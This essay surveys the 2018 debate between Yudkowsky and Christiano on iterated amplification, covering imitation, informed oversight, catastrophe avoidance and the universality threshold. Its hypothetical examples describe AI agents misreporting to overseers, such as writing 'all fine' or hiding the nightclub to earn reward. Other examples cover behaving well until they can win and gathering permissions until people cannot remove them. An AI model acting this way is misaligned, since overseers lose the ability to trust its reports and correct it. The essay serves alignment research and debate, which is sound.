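That is about 0.37, or 1/e, after a million checks, and about 1/1,100 after seven million.

Odds of a thousand to one would be enough against a single dishonest predictor, but a large group of them can gamble. Suppose a million predictors each put all their probability on one sequence for the next ten coin tosses, with their guesses spread evenly over the 1,024 possible sequences. About a thousand of them will guess every toss correctly. On those tosses alone, each of these will look 1,024 times as credible as an honest predictor, which gave that sequence a probability of only 1 in 1,024. This nearly cancels the thousand-to-one odds from seven million checks. Yudkowsky therefore doubled the number of checks to fourteen million, which lowers a dishonest predictor's relative credibility to less than one in a million.

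Each check takes a day of somebody's thinking, so fourteen million checks would take one person about 38,000 years. Yudkowsky suspected that the developers might need this many checks to remove each bad predictor. Christiano's best guess was that a small fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, under plausible assumptions. He considered this a tricky mathematical problem, but not a very scary one compared with the others.

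The cases worth checking are also hard to find. A message of 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, so no predictor can output a table of all their probabilities. Yudkowsky could see how to compare the predictors' complete tables only with unlimited computing power, though he allowed that he might have overlooked another way. He also considered having one AI judge whether another's messages looked human, but the judge would have to be at least as smart as the AI it was judging, and the developers would need some reason to trust the judge. After five more minutes of thought, he believed he might see a way around this, but only for exact imitation.

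He saw no obvious way to run the scheme with inexact imitations. If every predictor is somewhat wrong about H, even honest predictors will disagree with one another, so a disagreement no longer shows that any of them is cheating.

Christiano did not defend the large group of predictors strongly. He said he had offered it as one possible answer when Yudkowsky asked how anybody could solve the problem, not as a necessary part of his proposal. Developers might reduce the computation required by representing the group implicitly instead of running a million separate predictors. But he had since become "quite pessimistic" about training such a group, partly because he thought even a million predictors weren't enough. By May 2018 he put more hope in verifying how a system would behave and in making its workings transparent.

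### What would have changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky also listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the method. He writes D for the amount of imperfection a version of the method allows, and a D-imitation is an imitation of a person with at most that much imperfection. Developers then combine many D-imitations into an amplified system and train a new agent to imitate it, again with imperfection D. He calls this new agent a DD-imitation. If H is the person, the D-imitation corresponds to the agent trained on H's unaided work, and the DD-imitation corresponds to the next agent.

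He would have to believe all of the following:

- Developers can build AIs capable of learning D-imitations and DD-imitations before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, in spite of the imperfections.
- Many D-imitations together are able enough to perform a "pivotal act", a single act with decisive effects on the world's future, and their individual alignment makes the whole system aligned. This must also remain true of DD-imitations.
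- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the imitating or get faithful imitations out of a group of mostly untrustworthy AIs.

Under the last condition, Yudkowsky asks why developers who could trust one powerful AI to imitate wouldn't use the same technique to align a powerful AI directly. For a group of untrustworthy AIs, he limits how much computing power and how many people the scheme can use. He suggests that a project might find 100 people trustworthy enough to imitate, though he thinks even this is asking a great deal. He says a scheme that used millions of people would need a government he didn't expect to exist.

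Yudkowsky asked Christiano to set the politics aside and address the technical conditions first. If Christiano had met those conditions with a plan that needed a moderately utopian world government, Yudkowsky would have been surprised and would have wanted to refine the plan, but he wouldn't have tried to carry it out. Christiano agreed that their disagreement was almost entirely technical.

Yudkowsky expected that, as things stood, such a project would never start if it waited for enough computing power and people, would fail if it used weak AIs to imitate humans, and would kill everyone if it used a superintelligence. He said nobody could get an aligned powerful AI this way "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

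### The July version

In July 2018, in the comments under Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky restated the objection without the human imitation. The FAQ had made clear that the first agent need not resemble a person, and Yudkowsky now spoke of a "corrigible alien" that developers would train by gradient descent on data labelled by humans. His argument can be set out like this:

1. The starting agent must be better than gradient descent at producing further corrigible agents, or the later rounds add nothing.
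2. Only a very intelligent agent could be that good at it.
3. An agent that intelligent is dangerous unless it is already aligned.
4. Gradient descent on human-labelled data can't align an agent that intelligent.

Conclusion: the first step produces a dangerous agent, and the induction has no first case.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with a comparison. He writes that a human with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned human with an IQ of 140, even if you run the first human for a thousand years.

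The thousand years matter because amplification adds something much like extra thinking time. In the Lisbon example, if each worker puts in one day, the twelfth agent could stand in for more than two thousand years of one person's work. Yudkowsky claims that an agent needs more intelligence to align a smarter one, and that no amount of extra time can substitute for it. This is an intuition that nobody has data on, because nobody has built a human mind of any IQ.

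The comparison also treats the starting agent as an inventor who designs a successor, but in iterated amplification, gradient descent produces the successor, and H and the helpers supply examples and judgements. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had understood the proposal. After setting out the argument, he predicted that the real Christiano would say the idea was something else.

The fourth premise rests on Yudkowsky's beliefs that trained networks will contain irregularities that training doesn't remove, and that deferring to somebody else is unnatural for an intelligent mind. In his view, a neutral training method doesn't prevent this, because a method with no aims of its own can still produce an agent that departs from what its developers asked for. That agent then helps to train the next one, and its contribution may not be neutral.

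Both versions reflect a general suspicion of roundabout methods. Yudkowsky wrote that people who want an aeroplane don't first learn to build birds, then join many birds into a platform that can carry more weight than one bird, and then join the platforms. They either understand aerodynamics well enough to build an aeroplane or they don't, and the repeated joining contributes nothing. Similarly, he thought that developers who knew how to make one corrigible agent that could produce others would know enough to build an aligned AI directly.

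The analogy is less decisive than it sounds, because some roundabout methods work. AlphaGo Zero reached its strength by training repeatedly on the results of its own searches, and its developers couldn't have written down its final judgements about Go positions at the start. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo isn't "weirdly recursive" in the same way, and referred to his May critique for the reasons.

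Jessica Taylor had earlier raised a milder doubt about where a safe first agent would come from, after talking with Christiano and Yudkowsky. Taylor pointed out that searching by brute force for agents that do well on small tasks, in the hope that they also do well on large ones, can produce misaligned agents. Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan to take whatever AI methods turn out to be most effective and make them safe. Taylor thought that if the plan was doomed, it was probably because finding one good AI system is far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into competitive aligned ones. On this view, a safe starting agent could exist even if Christiano's way of getting one failed.

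### What Yudkowsky granted

Yudkowsky still saw value in the work. He accepted that exact imitation would avoid the kind of training that creates the X-and-only-X problem, and that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, although it might still go wrong collectively. He thought the basic insight about trustworthy imitation might one day prove vital. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished Christiano knew how to use more.

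Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He did not understand why Yudkowsky thought them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He also thought that most of them would affect any other approach, including the more theoretical research that MIRI favoured.

### Which premises are empirical

An exact imitation of a person is, by definition, as trustworthy as that person would be in the same situation. But the imitation would be in a very strange situation, as one of a vast number of copies passing messages about a project that none of them fully understands. Whether a decent person would stay decent there is an empirical question, even if the copy is exact.

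An imitator must have the abilities it imitates, at least while it is imitating them, and this is also a conceptual point. It does not follow that the learning process must be smarter than the person or have aims of its own. Those are empirical claims about machine learning, and the danger in the May argument depends on them. The claim that gradient descent can't align a very intelligent agent is empirical too. Experiments on weaker systems are relevant to this claim, but Yudkowsky expects the trouble to come with greater intelligence, so success with weak systems would not by itself change his mind.

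How fast trust declines as an imitation gets worse is also an empirical question, but only once someone has chosen how to measure "worse". Yudkowsky's examples show that the choice of measure matters more than the amount of degradation, since he would trust a duller Christiano but not a near-perfect copy if something intelligent had chosen its few errors. Nobody had a measure that developers could compute and that distinguished careless errors from chosen ones.

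The July comparison between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 140 depends on a conceptual assumption about what the starting agent does, although it looks empirical. Yudkowsky's pessimism is reasonable if the agent has to invent a method for aligning something smarter than itself. But if it only has to help a person judge the work of an agent slightly more able than itself, the comparison is about the wrong task.

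The charge of circularity is the hardest to classify. Developers who have an aligned and very capable AI have, by definition, aligned a very capable AI. But an AI that they can trust to imitate people may fall well short of that. Developers can check imitation against what the person actually did, in any case they are willing to pay for, but they have no such standard for whether an AI is serving humanity well. A technique might therefore work for imitation and fail for everything else, in which case amplification would still add something. Yudkowsky's question about why developers wouldn't use the technique directly depends on the technique carrying over from imitation to other tasks, which can't be settled by definition.

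## The reply that a weak and imperfect start is enough

Christiano never set out his reply in one place. He wrote it as comments, some between the paragraphs of Yudkowsky's May critique and some under Zhu's FAQ in July. Together they make five claims:

1. Agents become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. A weak agent that does no harmful optimisation is therefore good enough to start from.
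2. If that agent is a bad imitation of a person, its errors will make it incompetent but not unsafe.
3. The method never relied on perfect imitation. It relies on overseers who can find out what an agent knows, and on training against the worst cases.
4. Developers only have to rule out failures they can't recover from, which leaves a wide margin around the behaviour they intend.
5. Developers can try the method many times on small systems before they build a dangerous one.

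He put most of these forward as things he hoped to achieve, and he had no proof of any of them.

### Where harmful optimisation comes from

Yudkowsky had objected that good people can do bad things together without knowing it. Suppose thousands of them carry out a huge computation by hand, each copying symbols from one slip of paper to another according to written rules. None of them understands what the computation is for, so their goodness can't affect its result.

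Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He thought that specific optimisation pressures cause misalignment, and that it isn't "a thing that magically happens", so he wanted to keep those pressures out of both the weak agents and the way developers combine them.

This is a weaker requirement on the starting agent than goodness. Imagine two booking programs. One compares the prices of three hotels and picks the cheapest. The other evaluates thousands of possible messages to the client and sends the one most likely to get a booking approved, which will sometimes be a lie. Neither program is good or bad in the way a person is, but only the second does the kind of search Christiano wants to exclude.

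However, a search can arise without anyone designing it. Yudkowsky worried that enough agents passing messages might together carry out something like a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates, keeps the best and varies them. If "best" means whatever the agents approve of most, he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, and that "then we're back to square one". He thought the open question was whether people can divide up intellectual work without this happening, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

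A search can also arise inside a single agent. According to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, an agent that competently imitates human decisions should end up with something like a human planning process, because planning produced those decisions. If H compares flights before choosing one, a simple program that reproduces H's choices probably compares flights too. But a planner has a goal, and the imitator's goal could differ from H's while producing the same choices in training. A table of H's past answers would contain no planner, but it couldn't answer new questions.

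Christiano can accept this, since he wants to exclude only harmful optimisation. But then he can't assume that a weak imitator doesn't plan and is therefore safe. Developers need a way to tell which kind of search a trained network contains.

Other researchers think the danger from imitators is small. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think all six fail. These include Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about a predictor that chooses what to attend to, and one that Christiano made in 2016. The paper's conclusion is encouraging for the method in general, but it concerns very capable learners, which should imitate people well, while Christiano's starting agent would imitate them badly.

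### Whether a bad copy is only clumsy

Christiano expected the early imitations to "mess up all over the place". They might even be too incompetent to use, and amplification would then have to fix that. He wanted to arrange things so that an agent could be much less intelligent than the person it imitated without becoming misaligned.

He had already explained why this doesn't happen automatically in an earlier essay, *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. In its example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

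By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time, though nobody wants a robot that does this. Its behaviour then matches the person's in the 5 per cent of trials where the person fails. If it stacked the blocks slowly instead, it would never match, because the person never takes ten seconds.

With blocks, the error only makes the robot useless, but it could do more damage in an agent that is supposed to keep its overseer informed. Suppose that after each booking H writes an accurate report of anything that went wrong, except that 5 per cent of the time H is tired and writes "all fine" without checking. An agent too weak to write accurate reports can still write "all fine", and by the same calculation its closest imitation of H is to write it every time. Although nothing in this agent searches for a way to deceive anybody, H stops hearing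 about mistakes, so the agent has lost part of what would have made it corrigible.

So whether imitation errors reduce only the system's competence depends on which errors the training favours. Christiano reached a similar conclusion in the essay. Developers who train an imitator have no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and what it does depends on how it approximates behaviour it can't reproduce exactly.

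He thought the most obvious remedy was to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The rater would score the slow stacker highly. But a system that maximises a rater's score may learn to fool the rater, which is the danger that made imitation attractive.

Christiano thought this danger depends on how strong the agent is. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he suggests that maximising approval suits weak reasoners, who are unlikely to fool their user, and that imitation suits reasoners powerful enough to imitate people successfully. That favours approval for the starting agent. But he also expected practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and below human level in others, so an agent that is very bad at handling blocks might still write very persuasive reports.

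### What the overseer has to know

Christiano didn't rely on perfect imitation, so he needed another way to deal with the X-and-only-X problem, such as the hidden transmitter in the cube solver. His proposal had two parts. First, an overseer must be able to look at such a program and recognise that the agent optimised it for something besides solving cubes, which Christiano calls informed oversight. Second, developers must use worst-case techniques to find any situations in which an agent would behave this badly, or show that there are none. He wrote that if somebody convinced him either part was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

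Arbital's *Informed oversight* formally states the overseer's problem. A strong agent B, with utility function U, oversees a weak agent A. B gives A a reward B(y) for each output y, and wants this reward to make A try as hard as it can to achieve a high U(y). The scheme works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict which way B's estimate is wrong. B can fail this condition even if it is smarter than A.

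Suppose A recommends hotels and has learned from thousands of reviews that the Miramar is next to a nightclub. B sees only prices and photographs. It scores the Miramar 8 and the quieter Bela Vista 7, though it would have given the Miramar 4 if it had known about the nightclub. A is being trained to maximise its reward, so it recommends the Miramar. This can happen even if B is better than A at every kind of reasoning, because B doesn't know about the nightclub.

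Christiano therefore requires the overseer to be able to work out all the information the agent has about how good a proposed action is. He considers this easier than fully understanding the agent. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably has no information that its user lacks, even though running it is much easier than designing the line by hand. A large network is harder to oversee, because it may have learned facts in training that the overseer would not find through any explicit procedure. He thinks developers need this informed oversight even if they train only on examples, to guard against sophisticated reasoning inside the agent.

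One way to learn what the agent knows is to reward it for explaining itself. Christiano raised the possibility of training the agent to maximise the sum of the overseer's evaluation of an action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. One problem, which William Saunders identified in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is that a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation.

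In the hotel example, suppose a full explanation earns 1 point and a vague one earns half a point. If A recommends the Miramar and stays vague, it gets 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. If it mentions the nightclub, it gets 4 + 1 = 5. Recommending the Bela Vista with a full explanation would get 7 + 1 = 8, so A still recommends the Miramar and doesn't mention the noise. A larger bonus for explanations would reverse this choice, but it would also push A towards whatever is easiest to explain.

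Christiano also suggests letting the explainer, a network that generates explanations, use part of the agent. If the two share weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the explainer can draw on whatever the agent used to notice the nightclub.

All this is hardest for the first agent's overseer, an unaided person who can't share weights with a network. The overseer may be far more intelligent than the agent, but Arbital explains why intelligence isn't enough. The overseer has the best chance if the agent knows hardly anything that they don't. This favours a weak start but counts against the starting agent in Zhu's FAQ, which learns from something as large as Wikipedia. That agent might be limited in many ways and still know thousands of relevant facts that its overseer doesn't.

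### Failures nobody can undo

Yudkowsky worried about irregularities in trained networks. Christiano replied that a network didn't have to match the intended behaviour exactly, as long as it never failed catastrophically. By that he meant a failure that people could never recover from, even if it happened in the laboratory. An example is breaking the mechanism that developers use to correct the agent, as opposed to a mistake like booking the wrong hotel.

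He hoped that an agent could be very conservative about anything irreversible and still do its job. For this to work, the extra caution must not make the task much harder to learn, and the training method must be able to tell apart an agent that stays well clear of catastrophe and one that would cause it in some rare case.

A commenter doubted that avoiding catastrophe is a separate, limited part of the problem, because if people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, all of its reasoning affects whether a catastrophe happens.

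Another comment in the same discussion made a related objection mathematically. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it responds to each observation o with an action a. Christiano wants good performance on average and no catastrophe in any case, which comes to maximising something like

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o)).

Here f scores ordinary performance, E averages over observations, c scores how catastrophic a response is, and max selects the worst response to any observation. Both terms score decisions one at a time, but what people want often depends on how decisions fit together. If two copies of an agent each book a hotel for half of the same party, they may choose hotels that are each perfectly good but on opposite sides of Lisbon, and V would still be as high as possible.

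Christiano answered that avoiding catastrophe was never supposed to fix this. He regarded making an agent predictable as a separate problem, like making it good at chess. That seems fair for hotels, but less convincing when the harm is spread over many decisions. An agent might collect a hundred permissions, each of which H could easily revoke, until H could no longer manage without it. The result might be irrecoverable even though no single step would count as such.

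Yudkowsky doesn't think the width of the margin is the main issue. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he considers it too difficult to get a significant chance of anyone surviving, by any strategy at all. He would be content with an AI that fell far short of its developers' intentions, as long as it left some people alive.

### Practising on small systems

Yudkowsky also wrote there that none of this is impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. They have no such textbook, so a lot depends on how many mistakes they can recover from while finding those ideas.

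In 2018 he thought Christiano's plan was for a complicated recursive scheme to work after only about six months of additional work. He didn't expect it to work on the first try, or even the tenth. He compared it with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique that trains one network to produce fake images and another to spot them. He wrote that if Christiano were right about training, GANs would have worked almost the first time anybody tried them. Christiano pointed out that they had. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, reported getting them to work on the night he thought of them.

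GANs later proved unstable, and Christiano said he would be happy if alignment turned out the same way. He wanted the alignment work to stay small compared with the effort of making AI more capable, and he wanted people to be able to do it alongside that effort instead of at the end. They could then run many experiments on scaled-down systems whose failures would do little harm.

He drew a comparison with cryptography. Programmers may need several attempts to write an encryption library that works at all, and a few more when they first scale it up. After that, they run the same algorithm with longer keys as eavesdroppers get faster computers. He said Yudkowsky's position was like insisting that stronger eavesdroppers will always require a lot of extra work.

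Christiano's rough estimate was that alignment has a more than one in three chance of being one of the tasks that scale this cleanly. He estimated that Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that it isn't. Christiano's own odds are compatible with believing that alignment will probably need continual patching. He said that he put significant probability on that, and that even if Yudkowsky fully convinced him of it, he would still be far from endorsing MIRI's public position.

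Developers who practice on small systems learn only about the problems that small systems have. An agent that behaves well until it can win would pass every test while it was weak. Systems may also stop being weak sooner than developers expect. According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. If Yudkowsky is right, developers might learn little about the first dangerous system from the last harmless one.

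### Starting from noise

In a later comment, Christiano described a version that needs no safe agent at the start. He wrote that developers can either begin with something aligned or design the amplification step to work from "some arbitrary initialization". In the second case, the first agent can be an untrained network, as in Cotra's outline, and the system's safety has to come from H.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested this version on five puzzles in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In each puzzle, the agent, which they call X, sees a large set of facts and has to answer questions about them.

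| Puzzle | What X has to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
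| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The shuffle puzzle shows how X can learn from a random start. Suppose the question is where a card ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks X where the card is after six shuffles, asks where a card in that position would be after another six, and looks up the last shuffle directly. At first X's answers are worthless. But H can answer questions about two or three shuffles without X, by looking up each shuffle in turn, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and once X has learned these, about eight to fifteen. Two more rounds extend the range to 63 shuffles.

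H also checks some of X's answers. In the shortest-path puzzle, H asks X for the next point on the route and tests whether a link leads there. If X's answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, H can return a question mark instead of passing on a wrong answer.

To save H's time, the researchers trained another network, H′, to imitate H's recorded decisions. H′ then worked with X to produce the answers X was trained on. The researchers started with puzzles of size 8 and made them harder, up to size 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data.

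X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a similar network trained on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X needed at most 24,000 calls to H. H only had to show how to split a question and combine the results, which is much simpler to learn than the whole task.

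The experiment answers the complaint that amplifying noise can only give more noise. Nobody told X whether its answers were correct, so the experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's point that AlphaGo had an outside standard and amplification has none. But H was a short program that the researchers wrote, and its method was correct for every puzzle, so in effect they had built the standard into H. They say the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

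The experiments also did not test whether the method is safe, and were not meant to. A wrong answer about a shuffle harms nobody, and X had no overseer it could gain by misleading. A threshold of 85 per cent is sensible for average accuracy, which is what the experiments measured, but an agent could pass it while failing catastrophically once in a thousand cases. The use of H′ also matters if safety is supposed to come from the human, because X learned mostly from this network's imitation of H. In a real application, X would pick up any flaw in that imitation.

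Later work has moved from toy puzzles to language models. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained several weak models on human-labelled data, combined their predictions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and used the combination to supervise a stronger model. The stronger model did significantly better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Their method resembles a round of amplification and distillation, except that the weak models pool their predictions instead of dividing the task. Like the 2018 experiment, it is evidence that weak supervisors can produce a more capable agent, and the reported gains are in performance.

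Christiano did not think amplification had to start from a human. He considered it reasonably likely that developers would eventually start from a simple "core" for corrigible reasoning instead. They would then need to know that the core was sound, so amplification would still need a trustworthy starting point.

### When the learner is the danger

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 experiment, suggested what may be the best answer to Christiano on Yudkowsky's behalf in a 2017 Facebook discussion, which a reader reposted on LessWrong in 2022. Yudkowsky had opened the discussion with a deliberately oversimplified account of the dispute. He said he expected whatever is inside a large enough black box to kill its makers, and gave the example of natural selection, which accidentally produced humans with aims of their own. He thought any training process able to predict complicated human judgements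 would be strong enough to have the same kind of accident.

Christiano called this picture mostly correct and agreed with it for an arbitrarily large black box. But he argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent almost guarantees that intelligence rises continuously, so the gap between the smartest aligned AI and the one in training always stays small. He wanted to maintain alignment "as an inductive invariant", a property that each step passes on to the next, so developers never have to add it suddenly to a very powerful system.

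Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would say an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that nobody was likely to have one. On this view, developers would need a very powerful learner to get even a very dim aligned AI, and that learner would be powerful enough to produce dangerous optimisers inside itself. Shlegeris added that a long sequence of slightly smarter agents would probably be too slow to compete, so somebody else would build an AI with an IQ of 200 directly.

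Shlegeris's argument differs from Yudkowsky's July 2018 claim that the starting agent must be very intelligent to produce good successors. Shlegeris's applies even if the agent is as unintelligent as Christiano wants, because the danger is in the search for that agent. If only a very large network can learn to be an unintelligent but reliably helpful assistant, the same network could also learn to be something much more intelligent and less helpful, and developers would have to know which they had. Keeping the gaps between later agents small doesn't help, because this problem arises before there is an aligned agent.

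Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI, similar in kind to the ones that existed then. He argued that anyone who thought this step impossible should be willing to say what those systems couldn't do, or to claim that nobody could align them. He also thought AlphaGo Zero had weakened the doubts about feasibility, because it had become the most impressive example of reinforcement learning to date by using a sequence of players that learned from one another. Shlegeris answered, again for Yudkowsky, that existing networks were too weak to help much with amplification, and that the improvements that would make them useful, such as memory and planning, would also bring the dangerous optimisers.

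The argument then depends on how large a network has to be before it can learn to be safe. Christiano later asked almost the same question about corrigibility, namely how much bigger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task. If it only has to be slightly bigger, developers can get a dim, corrigible agent from a learner not much stronger than they would need for any dim agent, and Shlegeris's objection is much weaker. The objection holds if the model has to be enormously bigger, even though the agent itself is harmless. Neither Christiano nor Shlegeris had evidence on how much bigger it has to be.

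In July 2018, Christiano made two concessions that limit his reply. He agreed that any safe way of amplifying agents could probably also produce a safe AI without repeated rounds of training, though that AI would need a very large amount of computation. He called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He also rejected the claim, which Yudkowsky had imagined him making, that later agents would be safe because earlier agents had trained them. He said that in practice he nearly always meant training by gradient descent, and he "totally" agreed that the AI it produces has to work. Developers can begin with random noise, but the first capable agent they train from it must already be free of harmful optimisation.

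## Whether an agent weak enough to be safe is able enough to start from

Christiano's reply limits how capable the starting agent can be, because people must be able to survive its mistakes. But amplification also requires the agent to be capable enough that some number of copies can together do something one copy can't, and that later rounds keep improving on it. The reply works only if the minimum ability amplification needs is lower than the maximum that is safe.

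Starting from an untrained network doesn't remove the need for a minimum level of ability. The person, H, then does all the work in the first round, so that minimum applies to H and to the agent trained on H's work.

### The universality threshold

Christiano suspects that a reasoner above a certain level of ability could in principle work out anything, given enough time and copies of itself. He calls this level a universality threshold. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he thinks chimpanzees are below it and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

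Zhu supports this by claiming that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller and easier ones. The FAQ defines a reasoner as universal if it can carry out any Turing machine by reflection. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, and for any calculation a computer can do, there is a Turing machine that can do it.

Taken literally, this condition is easy to meet. A clerk with unlimited paper who never makes a copying error could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that proves theorems, without learning any mathematics. But amplification is safe only if the reasoner reaches its conclusions by steps it understands.

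In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define a property closer to this. A question-answering system A has it if A is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. For example, if C predicts flight cancellations from weather data, A must be able to find out whatever C has learned about the weather. Christiano writes that whether amplification can keep scaling appears to depend on whether a big enough team of people could do reasoning of any complexity. The alternative is that some kinds of reasoning work but humans fundamentally can't understand them.

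In his May critique, Yudkowsky described a reasoner below the threshold, a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the first extra hour adds 100 rating points, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The network will never gain more than 200 points in total. Developers could train a second network to start in the state the first one reaches after many hours, but running the second network for longer would not exceed the same limit.

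Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time to think. That is a weaker assumption than humans being able to work out anything at all, and it may be enough for the proposal to work.

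### From an IQ of 120 to Fermat's last theorem

Zhu defends the threshold with a chain of estimates about Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Zhu thinks we have poor intuitions about what billions of years of thought could achieve, so it may be less absurd than it seems that somebody with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem alone.

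| Reasoner | Estimate | Years to prove the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 180 | Could prove it in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic | 2,000 |
| IQ 160 | Needs 100 years to match one year at IQ 180 | 200,000 |
| IQ 140 | Needs 100 years to match one year at IQ 160 | 20 million |
| IQ 120 | Needs 100 years to match one year at IQ 140 | 2 billion |

The total is 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

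Zhu considers the 2,000 years feasible because people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But thousands of them worked on it, and they taught and corrected one another. The estimate depends on one immortal person being able to replace them all without getting stuck on a mistake that a colleague would have noticed.

Each factor of 100 assumes that the less able person can, in a century, reproduce any year of the abler person's work, even the year with the hardest idea, and understand the result well enough to build on it in the next century. The chain also applies the same factor to every gap of 20 IQ points, though nobody has measured how many extra years of thought make up for such a gap.

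An error in one of these numbers might matter very little. If a person with an IQ of 120 needs 10,000 years to match one year at 140, the total rises to 200 billion years. In the Lisbon example, H worked with three copies of the agent in each round. If each worker works for one day and distillation loses nothing, the twenty-fifth agent would do the equivalent of about 3.5 billion years of work, and the twenty-ninth about 280 billion. Raising the estimate a hundredfold therefore adds only four rounds.

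But suppose the proof contains one idea that a person with an IQ of 120 can't grasp however long they think. The factor at that step is then infinite, and no number of rounds is enough. The argument needs every factor to be finite, though none has to be anywhere near 100.

Fermat's theorem is also a favourable example because people can check a proof line by line. The less able person can therefore tell whether a century of work has succeeded. Nobody has a comparable check for whether an agent is aligned. So Zhu could be right about the theorem while Yudkowsky is right that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years.

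### A start that is short of time

The restricted question-answering system in the FAQ is meant to be weak enough to be safe but able enough to start from. Zhu compares it to Wolfram|Alpha, an online service that computes answers to factual questions, but imagines something much better. It would understand how things work well enough to combine what it has read and answer new questions about the physical world or how people behave. Zhu calls it "something like a proto-AGI", an early form of general AI.

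Such a system might be above the universality threshold, and developers would keep it weak by limiting how long it can think about each answer. A good chess player with two seconds per move plays badly but still understands chess. Amplification would restore the thinking time by using many short calls on one problem. Limiting thinking time is a better way to weaken an agent than limiting its understanding, which amplification might not be able to restore.

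However, amplification also removes the limit that made the system safe. A million calls together would be long enough to plan something dangerous, even though a single call might be too short. Safety in later rounds therefore depends on how the calls work together and how training has changed the agent. Zhu's argument is also conditional on the first assistant being a universal reasoner, and learning a great deal from Wikipedia doesn't by itself make a system one.

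### Workers who live for a day

The person in the Fermat example remembers two billion years of work. Yudkowsky asked how a system of agents that each run for at most one day in total could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The agents are bright, know only arithmetic at the start of the day and can understand algebra by the end.

Training a network is like walking down a hillside in fog, where height is the network's error. The slope shows which way is down, but the walker also needs to know how quickly the slope changes to choose the length of a step. In one dimension, a good step is the slope divided by its rate of change, so if the slope is 6 and changes by 2 per metre, the step should be 3 metres. For a network with a million weights, these rates fill a table with a trillion entries, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimisation finds a good step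 without writing out the table.

The hillside explains what the method is for, but nobody could build the method from it. Yudkowsky chose the example because he thought no simple metaphor would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. He also thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent the metaphor.

He conceded that the agents might succeed by carrying out the steps of a smarter program that none of them understood. Each would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Their good intentions would not affect the result, as with the people copying symbols by hand. Even if they are allowed to break the rules whenever they like, they don't know when to do so, because they don't know whether the system is using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil.

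Christiano had described almost the same difficulty in *Capability amplification* (2016). He asked how people who have never encountered calculus, each working for one day, could together write a very good textbook on general relativity, and said this "sounds like a hard problem." A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

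The essay also defines terms for describing which agents amplification can produce. If A⁺ is the agent produced by amplifying A, then an agent C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if developers can get from A to C through a series of such steps. An obstruction divides all possible agents into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying an agent in the lower group never produces one as good as any in the higher group. In these terms, the universality threshold is the claim that amplification faces no obstructions that matter if it starts from a sufficiently able agent.

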